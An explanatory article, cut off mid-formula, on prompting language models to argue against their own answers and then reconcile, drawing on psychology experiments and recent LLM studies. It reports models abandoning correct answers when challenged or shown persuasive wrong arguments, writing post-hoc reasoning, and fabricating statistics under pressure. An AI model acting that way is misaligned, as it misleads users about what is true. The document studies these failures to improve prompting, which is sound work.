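# Asking a language model to argue both sides before it concludes

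## What the technique is and where it came from

Asking a language model to argue both sides is a prompting technique. The prompt tells the model to write the strongest argument it can against its first answer, or for a rival one, and then to weigh the two sides before concluding. The argument for the other side is the opposing case. The weighing is the reconciliation step, in which the model keeps, changes or qualifies its answer. A scaffold is a fixed set of instructions that takes a model through steps like these. The idea of arguing both sides is much older than language models. Psychologists were trying it on people by 1980, and their experiments already showed many of the benefits prompt writers now hope for and some of the problems they should worry about.

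Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gives an example of what the technique is for. He asked ChatGPT-4o about the "too much choice" effect, the claim that people with many options often choose nothing or are less satisfied with their choice. The answer covered the effect, its causes, the evidence for it and ways to avoid it, but omitted a large meta-analysis of 50 experiments that had found an average effect of virtually zero. When Hills then asked the model whether it could be wrong, its reply immediately included the controversy. He stopped there, but a reconciliation step would have involved asking for a conclusion that took both answers into account. A reasonable conclusion might be that a long menu puts some people off in some settings, but the average effect across experiments is close to zero, so nobody should shorten a menu because of this effect alone.

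### Why an answer comes out one-sided

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the question *x* and everything it has written so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

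A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the start of an answer affects everything after it. If an answer opens by affirming that too much choice makes people unhappy, the rest tends to support that view, because claims are mostly followed by support in the writing that models learn from. A model can still write "however" at any point, and often does.

A second cause is the model's training data. Hills points out that a failed replication often gets far fewer citations than the original finding, so a model is more likely to produce the popular version of a claim. The counter-evidence may still be in the model even when its answer leaves it out. Hills gave ChatGPT-4o a multiple-choice question from a medical benchmark about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that the benchmark's makers had invented. The model picked an answer and justified it by analogy with real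 medicine. When asked whether it could be wrong, it answered that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Hills then made up a disease of his own, in case the Glianorex was in the training data, and the model identified that one as fictional too.

He ran each case more than ten times with much the same outcome, but this is a demonstration without accuracy scores. His worked cases also all begin with a flawed answer, so they don't show how the same question affects a sound one. A model that can always find something to say against its own answer will do so even when the answer is sound.

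The order of the text matters a great deal because a model's answer depends on what it has already written. An opposing case in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, can therefore change the conclusion. An opposing case that comes after the conclusion cannot change it unless a reconciliation step reopens the matter. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought without being asked, may already raise objections there. If they do, a scaffold has less to add, though how much less is an empirical question. Hills reports comparable results with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, which suggests that a long chain of thought does not by itself bring the counter-evidence into the answer. The model may also have settled on its answer before writing the chain of thought, which would make that reasoning a post-hoc rationalisation.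 Researchers look for signs of this in the model's internal activations.

### Four things a scaffold might improve

People who recommend the technique tend to say it gives "better" answers, which can mean at least four things. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Argument quality is how well the text identifies and addresses the relevant considerations, whatever it concludes.

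Asking a model to argue both sides can make its response more thorough but less accurate, or less faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model is asked whether Mercury or Venus is hotter and answers, "Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat." That is correct but considers only one factor. When asked to argue both sides, the model adds that Mercury is much nearer the Sun and that its day side reaches about 430 °C, then decides that distance from the Sun matters most and answers Mercury. A reader grading for range of considerations would prefer this response, and the facts it cites are true, but its conclusion is wrong. Alternatively, the model might settle on Venus before writing the case for Mercury and keep that answer. The response would then be as accurate as the first and more fully argued, but less faithful, because it would describe a weighing that played no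 part in the result.

### The experiments on people

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reported the earliest relevant experiments, which concerned calibration. Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that each answer they chose was right. People are consistently overconfident in such estimates. The researchers suspected that people look for evidence in favour of the answer they have picked and overlook the rest.

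In the first experiment 68 people, after exclusions, answered ten questions in the ordinary way. They then answered ten more for which they had to fill in a two-by-two table, with reasons for and against each of the two answers, before they chose. The second experiment, with 200 people, cut the task down. People chose first, and then wrote one reason that supported their choice, or one that contradicted it, or one of each. The calibration score in the table below is

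$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(p_k-c_k)^2$$

where *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of answers at confidence level *p<sub>k</sub>*, *c<sub>k</sub>* is the share of those answers that were correct, and *N* is the number of all answers. Zero is perfect. Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus the share correct. Each cell gives the figure without reasons and then with them, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

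| What people wrote | Share correct | Overconfidence | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against both answers | .629 → .669 | .091 → .028* | .022 → .005* |
| One supporting reason | .624 → .622 | .098 → .094 | .020 → .018 |
| One contradicting reason | .638 → .653 | .074 → .052 | .015 → .009* |
| One of each | .645 → .646 | .067 → .057 | .012 → .006 |

Writing supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of them. Writing contradicting reasons gave people a better sense of how much they knew, though accuracy did not rise significantly in any group. People found contradicting reasons hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 asked for them wrote mostly supporting reasons instead. The main analysis excluded those 11, but the result held when they were included.

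The last row is the most relevant to prompt writers, since "give one reason for and one against" is about the most natural way to ask for both sides. That instruction produced no significant improvement. Koriat and colleagues had expected it to work, and they tested 44 more people, who wrote their two reasons before choosing an answer. That did not help either. The contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one. In the first experiment, where people had written out all their reasons, confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (.66) but not with the strength of the reasons on the other side (.00 and −.02). Having to look for counter-evidence lowered people's confidence across the board, but the strength of that evidence on each question seems to have had little effect. A scaffold therefore needs a reconciliation step, because writing down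 an opposing case does not ensure that it gets its due weight.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the idea in two experiments. One examined how people take in new evidence on social issues, where they tend to find studies that support their views more convincing. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were told explicitly to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite gives people a specific task rather than just a goal, and most scaffolds for language models also assume that this works better. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that considering any plausible alternative outcome, not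 just the exact opposite, would work because it leads people to imagine several.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) took up accuracy in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*. The average of many people's guesses usually beats the typical guess, because errors in opposite directions cancel, and they wanted to get some of that benefit from one person. If a first guess misses the truth by *e* and a second misses it by *d* on the other side, the average misses by |*e* − *d*|/2, which is less than *e* whenever *d* is less than 3*e*. A second guess that errs in the other direction can therefore be much worse than the first, and the average will still be better than the first guess alone. For example, if an event happened in 1700 and someone guesses 1720 and then 1670, the average is 1695, which is closer than either guess.

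They had 101 students at the University of Basel date 40 historical events. Half of the students later simply guessed again. The other half, with their first guesses in front of them, followed four steps: assume the first guess is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons suggest it is too high or too low, and make a new guess. Averaging the two guesses cut the error by 4.1 percentage points in this group and by 0.3 in the group that just guessed again. Averaging the first guess with a random other person's would have cut it by 7.1. Of the 50 students who followed the steps, 12 ended up less accurate. The second guesses alone were not reliably better than the first, so the gain came from averaging the two.

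Even that gain is in dispute. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalyzed the same data and found that students who merely guessed again had repeated their first answer 20% of the time, against less than 1% for the others. A repeated answer counts as zero improvement. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median improvement over the 40 events, and that median was zero for 29 of the 51 students in the plain group. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. On that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from a starting error of about 131. In their 2013 reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig conceded that the advantage depends on the measure. They also argued that people really are reluctant to change their minds, and that a measure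 should not remove the effect of that reluctance. That seems fair, but the one clear effect of their instruction is then that people change their answers more often, which helps only if the new answer is better or someone averages the two. The right comparison for such an instruction, with people or language models, is simply asking again.

### Two warnings

An assigned critic may help a group less than a sincere one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that included a person who really held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. In the devil's advocate groups, the other members either did not know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. Groups with a sincere minority produced more and better solutions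 than groups in any of these three conditions. The researchers also cited an earlier study, which found that a devil's advocate mostly led people to bolster the view they started with.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and all the arguments they saw from the others were pre-programmed. The dissenter's arguments were word for word the same whether participants thought the dissenter believed them or was playing a role assigned by the experimenter. Nemeth's own explanation of why sincerity matters, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone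 who is pretending.

A language model that writes an opposing case on request is always arguing a position it was assigned. It is hard to say how far the warning applies to models, since the effect in people seems to depend on how they judge one another, while a model in a scaffold is reading its own text. But the instruction to argue the assigned position remains in the context at the reconciliation step, and the model may well find a case easier to dismiss when the prompt has labelled it an exercise.

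Asking for too many counterarguments can also make a bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires*, by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, examines hindsight bias, the habit of finding an outcome more predictable once one knows it. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told who had won and asked to list either two or ten ways the other side might have won. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Among those who knew that side had won, the estimate was 58% for students who listed nothing, 54% for those who listed two ways it might have lost, and 68% for those who listed ten. The difference between 58% and 54% was not significant. Sanna and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of finding ten reasons, which people take as a sign that few exist.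 Students rated the difficulty of listing ten at 6 on a seven-point scale, against 3 for listing two.

Sanna's later record is a reason for caution about these numbers. He left the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, presented evidence of "odd statistical patterns", according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). The site later counted eight retractions of his papers (*Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*). But the mechanism had support before the 2002 paper. Sanna and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Schwarz and others in which people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall six.

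A model can produce ten objections as easily as two, so the kind of strain the students reported is unlikely to cause the same result. But a long list could still cause it, because the seventh and eighth objections are usually weaker than the first. If the model finds most of the objections easy to answer in the reconciliation step, it may end up more confident in its original answer than it should be.

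## Writing the prompt for the opposing case

A prompt writer can ask for an opposing case in a single line after the answer, or set up separate model sessions that argue with each other. The five patterns below are ordered from least work to most. Any of them can produce a case that reads well but doesn't improve the answer, so a good prompt also makes a bad opposing case easy to spot.

### A follow-up question

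The cheapest pattern needs no planning. The user reads the answer and then sends something like this:

> Could you be wrong? Give the strongest reason to think so, and say whether it changes your answer.

Hills's prompt is just the first four words. He tried it on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, with default settings and a new chat for each of three cases. One case was a word-association task in which the model had to assign "Sara" or "John" to each of fourteen words and write nothing else. It assigned all seven family words, such as "home" and "wedding", to Sara, and all seven work words, such as "salary" and "career", to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

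When asked about the fictional Glianorex disorder, the model first chose option A, although it could have chosen "I don't know or cannot answer". The benchmark's makers had found that even the best model they tested, GPT-4o, recognised the limits of its knowledge only 3.7% of the time. In the "too much choice" case, the model first described a famous experiment in which shoppers bought far more often from a display of 6 jams than from one of 24. In its second reply, it added failed replications and publication bias. Hills reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results comparable to those from DeepSeek-R1.

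These chats are good evidence that the question brings out missing knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a wrong answer from a right one. All three replies begin by agreeing that the model could be wrong, and a model that always agreed would have produced the same transcripts. How much a "yes" should worry the user depends on how often the model says it after right answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{right})}$$

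Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it says "yes" every time, a "yes" leaves the chance of an error at 20%. If it says "yes" after all 20 wrong answers and only 20 of the right ones, a "yes" raises that chance to 50%. Hills's cases all start from flawed answers, so they don't show how often a model says "yes" after a right answer.

He also didn't use a control prompt. "Tell me more about the evidence" might have brought up the failed replications just as well, since any second reply lets the model say more about the same topic. Scoring accuracy wouldn't have been much use, since the word task has no right answer and the Glianorex transcript doesn't show the model moving from A to "I don't know".

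*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) took 20 right answers from each of several models and counted harmful flips, which are changes from right to wrong. "Are you sure?" caused none in the more compliant models but flipped 20% of GPT-5.2's answers. Telling a model that it had evaluated the case incorrectly also caused flips, but a critique of its reasoning without that claim caused none in GPT-4T or GPT-5.2. Twenty answers per model is a small sample, but *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models. It applied five wordings of a request to revise to the same first answers to yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy fell under every wording, though least under the neutral one, and the more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful flips than helpful ones. A follow-up should therefore ask whether there is an error without implying that there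 is.

It should also leave the model room to reason in its reply. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which wrong answers three small models would keep after a challenge and which they would correct. When the researchers cut the replies short, the same probe could predict which right answers the models would abandon, with scores of 0.57 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the probe was detecting a general readiness to change answers, right or wrong. When the models had room to reason, the probe no longer improved on predictions based on their confidence in their first answers.

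*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of Hills's broader idea that techniques for debiasing people can work as prompts. It turns five such techniques into procedures for three models and compares them with eleven other debiasing methods on five benchmarks of social bias. Guided self-revision, alone or combined with training, took the top two average ranks. The paper also includes three reasoning benchmarks, which would show whether a method reduced bias by making the model worse at everything. The results are relevant to stereotypes like those in the Sara and John task, and much less so to factual questions.

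### Patterns that need more planning

A list of reasons can go into the original prompt, before the model has answered:

> List the best reasons for and against this claim, one sentence each. Include a reason only if you think it is sound. If one side has none, write "none". Then answer.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses a similar prompt that lets the model return "N/A" when it finds no valid argument. A list is quick to read, and an empty side is easy to notice, but the model seldom answers one reason with another when each is a single sentence. Koriat and colleagues had the same problem with people.

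When the possible answers are known, the prompt can ask for a case on each of them:

> The possible answers are A, B and C. For each one, argue why it could be right and why it could be wrong. Then choose the answer with the strongest case.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, call this Argument Generation. With *n* candidates, the model writes 2*n* arguments, one for and one against each, so no candidate is favoured at the start. In a variant, the model also identifies each argument's unstated assumptions and ranks the answers by how plausible those assumptions are. For an open question, the model has to propose the candidates itself, which works only if the right answer is among them. The method also depends on the right answer having the strongest argument. Its gains were mixed and smaller in large models. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest this may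 be because large models can argue convincingly for wrong options.

A third arrangement borrows the terms thesis, antithesis and synthesis from philosophy. The model answers, a second session attacks the answer, and the first session reconsiders. The second session gets an instruction such as:

> Here are a question and a proposed answer. Make the best case for a different answer. Say where the reasoning goes wrong, and end with the answer you are defending.

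Abbasloo (2026) tested this on 21 models in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*. His antithesis prompt tells the second session to challenge the answer even if it is correct. Every stage ends with a labelled final answer, so he could count how often the antithesis reached a different answer from the thesis. On grade-school maths problems, this happened 97% of the time with o1, 29.4% with o3-mini and 15.5% with GPT-5-nano. The last two models' first answers were right about 95% of the time, so agreeing with them was usually correct. But when the antithesis agrees with the thesis, the synthesis has no opposing case to work with, even though the transcript has all three parts.

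The most laborious pattern is a debate between instances that cannot see each other's drafts. Each of two sessions gets a side:

> You are arguing for [or against] this motion. Write an opening speech with two arguments. You will see the other side's speech only when both are finished.

Once both have finished, each session receives the other's speech:

> Here is the other side's speech. Before you answer a claim, quote it exactly.

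In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used this structure for 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave three speeches, so every debate produced six long texts to weigh. Each argument in an opening speech needed a one-sentence claim, a label showing whether its support was evidence or a principle, and an explicit link between the support and the claim. This format makes the speeches tedious to read, but readers can easily see which part of an argument is missing.

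### The choices inside each pattern

An opposing case written before the first answer can shape that answer, since the model hasn't yet committed to a position. Writing it afterwards gives it a definite claim to attack and lets the user request it only for answers that matter, but the model may then keep its first answer just because it came first. In an example from Abbasloo, GPT-5 got a physics question wrong and then received an antithesis with the correct answer, but its synthesis largely repeated the original mistake.

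Naming the rival answer in the prompt produces a committed case, and anyone can check whether the model argued for it. But that case can also persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for specific wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a new session, they showed each argument to the same model after it had answered the question correctly. With reasoning modes switched off, Qwen3.5-35B gave up its right answer 17.5% of the time, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Flips were most common in moral disputes (80.8%) and rarest in elementary mathematics (20.9%), where a model can check the working. The study did not test whether arguments for the right option would correct wrong answers, so it measures only the harm that naming a rival can do.

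Leaving the rival open, on the other hand, lets the model challenge the question's premise, as it could with the Glianorex question. A prompt to argue for option B would have produced a case for another answer about a disease that doesn't exist. Hirt and Markman's work on people also suggests that the alternative need not be the exact opposite. It makes sense to name the rival for a yes-or-no question, and for most other questions to ask for "the most plausible different answer, or a problem with the question".

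Using one context takes little compute and lets the model refer back to everything it has written, but the first case then influences the opposing one. Separate contexts avoid that only if the second session doesn't see the first draft. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), which applies debate to essay marking, gives its Skeptic both the essay and the Advocate's praise of it. The Skeptic can answer that praise directly, but the Advocate has already chosen which points to discuss, so the Skeptic may not mention faults in passages the Advocate ignored. If neither session sees the other's draft, the two cases are more independent, but they are also more likely to leave each other's points unanswered until a rebuttal round.

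A prompt that includes an argument from another session should not say who wrote the argument, since authorship has no bearing on whether it is sound. Nikeghbal and colleagues gave models the same wrong arguments either anonymously or with a note that the model had written them itself in an earlier session. The note increased flips in all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 in Qwen3.5-4B.

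A different model may bring different arguments. Abbasloo observes that a model's own antithesis tends to resemble its thesis in tone and structure. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.8% before any antithesis to 82.0% after it debated itself. When another model wrote the antithesis, accuracy after synthesis was 5.4 to 14 points higher than with self-debate, so at best it returned to about 96%. The choice of critic also matters, because models that rarely disagreed with themselves rarely disagreed with others either. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that arguments from other models were no more persuasive on average than a model's own, with a difference of −1.6 points. The model under challenge explained 76.7% of the variation in flips, and the source of the argument explained 12%. A second model is therefore worth trying when the first keeps producing the same objections, but the objections still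 need to be checked.

A sensible default is to ask for one to three reasons, each of which would change the conclusion if it held. Hills suggests asking for all the ways the answer could be wrong, and repeating the question until the model runs out. That suits a search for overlooked considerations better than a decision, where a long list can backfire. Making an argument longer doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive either. In *Who Flips?*, one-sentence arguments flipped 48.4% of right answers on average and ten-sentence arguments flipped 50.2%, although two of the smaller Qwen models flipped noticeably more often in response to the long ones.

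Requiring the model to quote the claim it attacks stops it from attacking an easier one. But some answers fail because of what they leave out, and a critic that has to quote the answer can miss this. ChatGPT-4o's account of the "too much choice" effect went wrong mainly by omitting the meta-analysis, so a critic looking for a false sentence to quote could have approved it. The prompt should ask the model to quote the claim or name what is missing.

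The prompt can include outside evidence so that the critic doesn't have to rely only on recall. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has models argue legal disputes in at most 300 words, using two versions of the prompt. One gives the facts of the case, and the other adds the principal arguments each side made. Both require the argument to be as strong as possible and "honest and faithful to the scenario presented". Supplying material makes the result much easier to check. It also limits the opposing case to what the user thought to include, and a user who already favours one answer may have collected mostly evidence for it.

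### How the opposing case goes wrong

The most common failure is probably a weak case that the model can dismiss in a sentence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, and an opposing case is for a position the model doesn't favour. One check is whether the answer would have to change if every objection in the case were true. If it wouldn't, the case is weak. Another check is to ask the model in a new session to argue for the rival position from the start, and see whether it makes a better case. Breaking the task into steps may also help. *ArgBench* (2026) describes one sequence, in which the model extracts the main conclusion and the premise, attacks each separately and then combines the attacks.

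A prompt that pushes too hard for objections can lead a model to invent facts. The devil's advocate prompt in *RedDebate* (2025) tells a model to disagree with the other side's responses whether or not they are correct, and to point out flaws "even if they are minor or speculative". When the answer is right, the model has few objections that are both true and damaging. Prasad and Nguyen's prompt creates a different risk by telling debaters that the judge will rank specific statistics and named, dated examples as the strongest evidence. A model without a search tool has to produce these from memory and may fabricate some. A precise figure or study with no source that anyone can open is a warning sign.

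A model's willingness to argue a case is not evidence that the case has merit. The models in *Who Flips?* could refuse to write a case for a wrong option, and on average they refused 13.5% of the time on questions they answered correctly and 11.6% on questions they got wrong. GPT-5.1 almost never refused. So the prompt has to let the critic report that it found no errors. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells its critic to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, to flag only a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and otherwise to write "No errors found." An agreeable model may write that too readily, which is a reason to make it say what it checked.

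Sometimes the opposing case only repeats the first case with caveats, such as "this is broadly true, but results may vary". *ARGORA* (2026) tells its models to take a stance of "agree" or "disagree" and forbids them from merely rephrasing the argument under review. Asking the critic to end with the answer it is defending exposes the problem, as it did in Abbasloo's counts. Abbasloo acknowledges that a different final answer is only a minimum standard, because the argument for it can still be shallow.

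The opposing case may also attack a claim the answer didn't make. If the answer says that a drug helps some patients, the critic might show that it doesn't help everyone, which looks like a refutation but doesn't contradict the answer. The quotation requirement helps if someone checks the quotes against the original, since a model can misquote.

### A complete prompt, worked through

The following example is invented, including the schools, the figures and the replies. People do disagree about whether a later school start improves exam results, but nothing in the example is evidence either way.

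> Does a later school start raise pupils' exam results? Use only these notes.
>
> Note A: Twelve schools moved their start from 8:00 to 9:00. Over the next two years their average exam mark rose from 60 to 64.
>
> Note B: Over the same two years, the average mark in similar schools that kept the 8:00 start rose from 60 to 63.
>
> Note C: Pupils in the twelve schools reported sleeping 25 minutes longer on school nights.
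>
> Note D: All twelve schools had volunteered for the change.
>
> Step 1. Answer in two sentences and give your main reason.
>
> Step 2. Quote the sentence your answer most depends on, or name something important your answer leaves out. Write the strongest case against your answer in at most 130 words. Give one to three reasons that would each change the conclusion if true, and name the note each one uses. Do not assume your answer is wrong. If you find no serious objection, write "No serious objection" and say what you checked.
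>
> Step 3. Weigh the two cases and give your conclusion.

Suppose the model answers in step 1: "Yes, a later start raises exam results. Marks rose by 4 points in the schools that moved to 9:00, because their pupils slept longer." A poor opposing case might then read:

> Some families may find a later start inconvenient. A 2021 study of 40,000 Norwegian pupils found no effect on marks. A later start does seem to help, although results will vary between schools. It also can't fix every problem in education.

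A reader in a hurry sees four objections and a citation. But the inconvenience has no bearing on exam marks, and the Norwegian study is in none of the notes. The third sentence agrees with the answer, and the fourth rejects a claim the answer never made. A good case takes hardly more effort to read:

> "Marks rose by 4 points in the schools that moved to 9:00, because their pupils slept longer." Similar schools that kept the 8:00 start gained 3 points over the same period (Note B), so the later start can explain only about 1 point of the rise. The twelve schools volunteered (Note D), and keen schools may have made other improvements at the same time. Pupils reported more sleep (Note C), but no note shows that those who slept longer were the ones whose marks rose.

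Each of these objections would change the answer, and anyone can trace each one to a note. They don't rule out a small benefit from later starts. The conclusion in step 3 might now be that the notes are consistent with a gain of about 1 point but don't establish its cause.

A simple program can check that the quoted sentence appears in the first answer and that the critic cites only notes that exist, but a reader still has to judge whether a note supports the objection. A useful second test, missing from Hills's demonstrations, is to run the prompt on a version where the first answer deserves to stand. Suppose Note B said that marks in the other schools stayed at 60, and Note D said that a lottery had chosen the twelve schools from a larger group of applicants. The best objections would then be modest, such as the small number of schools or the weak evidence about sleep. If the model argues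 just as forcefully against the first answer in both versions, its objections don't depend on the evidence, and the wording of step 2 needs more work.

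## Reconciling the two cases

The prompt about school start times ends with an instruction to weigh the two cases and give a conclusion, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them. The model could rank the arguments, write a synthesis, look for the fact that would decide between the cases, average two estimates, or pass both cases to a separate judge. These methods suit different questions, and using the wrong one can turn a correct answer into a vague or false one.

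### Five ways to reach a conclusion

Ranking suits practical decisions with many considerations, such as whether to accept a job in another city. The model puts the reasons from both cases into one list, removes the bad ones and orders the rest:

> Put the reasons from both cases in one list. Delete any that are false or repeat another. Rank the rest by how much each should affect the decision, and say which ones decide it.

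Putting the reasons from both cases in a single list makes it harder to neglect one side. People in Koriat and colleagues' experiment neglected the reasons against their answers. But the model may rank reasons by how well they read. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suspected something similar when large models gained little from their method.

A synthesis suits questions where each case can be right under different conditions, such as whether too much choice puts people off. The model summarizes what each case establishes, looks for a condition that determines which case holds, and builds the conclusion around that condition. The conclusion has to be a claim that evidence could contradict, such as "Long menus put off people who don't yet know what they want." "Choice can be good or bad" is not a synthesis, because it is compatible with any evidence.

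For a question with one right answer, the model should look for the deciding fact:

> Name one fact that would settle the question, whether or not either case mentions it. Check it if you can. If you can't, say which answer is more likely and how sure you are.

A model asked whether Mercury or Venus is hotter could argue for Mercury because it is closer to the Sun, or for Venus because it has a thick atmosphere. It could weigh these arguments for pages, but the measured surface temperatures settle the question, since Venus, at about 465 °C, is hotter than even Mercury's day side. Even when the model can't check the deciding fact, it can name it so that the user knows what to look up.

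Averaging suits quantities, such as dates, costs and durations. A user can copy Herzog and Hertwig's method by asking the model to assume its first estimate is off and make a second, then averaging the two. When the estimates differ by a large factor, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) usually makes more sense. For estimates of 100 and 10,000, the geometric mean is 1,000, whereas the ordinary average is 5,050 and mostly reflects the larger number.

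The last method is to hand both cases to a new session:

> Here are a question and two cases, A and B. Decide which answer the evidence supports better. You may reject both.

The judge's prompt should not identify which case began as the first answer, so that the judge does not favor its own draft. This method takes more text, and running it a second time with the cases in reverse order is worthwhile but adds more. It makes most sense for important questions that no single fact will settle.

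### Why a factual question should not end in a compromise

Suppose the two cases defend the years *a* and *b*, which are *D* years apart. One of them is right, and *a* is right with probability *p*. If only the exact year counts, choosing *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and choosing the midpoint never succeeds. If the cost of an error grows with its square, the expected costs are

$$\text{choose } a:\ (1-p)D^2 \qquad\qquad \text{choose the midpoint}:\ \tfrac{1}{4}D^2$$

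so the midpoint is the better choice whenever *p* is below 3/4. Someone budgeting for a building project, where a large error hurts far more than two small ones, may be right to split the difference. Someone asked for the year of a treaty is not.

Most factual questions have no midpoint between two answers. The model can still be unsure, but it should express that by lowering its stated confidence, without making the answer vague. It should answer "Venus, about 80% sure" rather than "each planet is the hottest in its own way." Asking for "a balanced conclusion" encourages the vague answer, so for these questions the reconciliation prompt should explicitly allow the model to adopt one case completely and reject the other.

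### Two tests of thesis, antithesis and synthesis

In a master's thesis at the University of Trieste, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) tested a scaffold in which the critic is free to agree. At the thesis stage, the model receives a question, the possible answers and the passages it needs. Software blocks every output except the listed answers, so the model picks one without writing any reasoning. At the antithesis stage, the same model chooses an answer again and explains why. At the synthesis stage, it receives all of this and gives a final answer, which can be one that neither earlier stage proposed.

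The questions require the model to combine several pieces of text. HotpotQA's "comparison" questions ask, for example, which of two magazines started first. Its "bridge" questions require following a chain of links, such as from a family to its hotel company and then to the city where the company has its head office. HotpotQA supplies no wrong answers, so Candussio had a small model, Phi-3-mini, write one for each question and corrected some by hand. WikiHop has more options and much longer passages, which the models read as summaries. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of correct answers at the thesis stage and then at the synthesis stage.

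| Model | HotpotQA comparison (352 questions) | HotpotQA bridge (1,000) | WikiHop (330) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 53.4 → 80.7 | 52.1 → 87.9 | 12.7 → 33.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 50.0 → 89.5 | 56.0 → 90.2 | 13.6 → 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.8 → 81.8 | 55.7 → 81.3 | 17.7 → 28.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.7 → 88.1 | 66.5 → 88.9 | 16.9 → 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 → 87.2 | 49.8 → 91.9 | 12.4 → 37.7 |

These gains are big, but they start from low accuracy. With two possible answers, random guessing gets 50%, and most of the first answers on HotpotQA did little better, even though the models had the relevant passages. Almost any prompt that let the models write a few sentences first would probably have helped. Candussio reports that the pipeline also consistently beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which is a fairer baseline. However, the pipeline writes two explanations where chain of thought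 writes one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the opposing view or the extra text caused the improvement.

The synthesis stage exists because the antithesis can wrongly reject a correct answer. In one of Candussio's examples, the model was asked whether Pablo Trapero or Aleksander Ford was born first, and it correctly chose Ford. The antithesis gave the right birth dates, 1971 for Trapero and 1908 for Ford, but recommended Trapero. The synthesis kept Ford. When a synthesis accepts a bad suggestion, the final answer is wrong, so for Phi-3-mini such losses can't exceed its final error rate of 19.3% on the comparison questions. The percentages in the table don't give a tighter limit, because each gain is the helpful flips minus the harmful ones.

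Candussio's prompts may also encourage the model to accept suggestions. The baseline synthesis prompt contains one worked example, where the first answer says the Sun is a planet and the suggestion corrects it. Another version has two examples. The suggestion agrees with the first answer in one and is right again in the other. No example shows the model keeping a right first answer when the suggestion is wrong. A reconciliation prompt that uses examples should include one like this.

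Abbasloo used the same three stages for a different purpose, to measure how well models reason under challenge. Besides requiring an attack on every answer, he tells the model at the synthesis stage to "update your answer" without mentioning that it can keep it. He scores the accuracy of the synthesis, *p<sub>S</sub>*, the change from the first answer, and a "dialectic score" that also rewards disagreement:

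$$DS = p_S\,\bigl(0.7 + 0.3\,OC\bigr)$$

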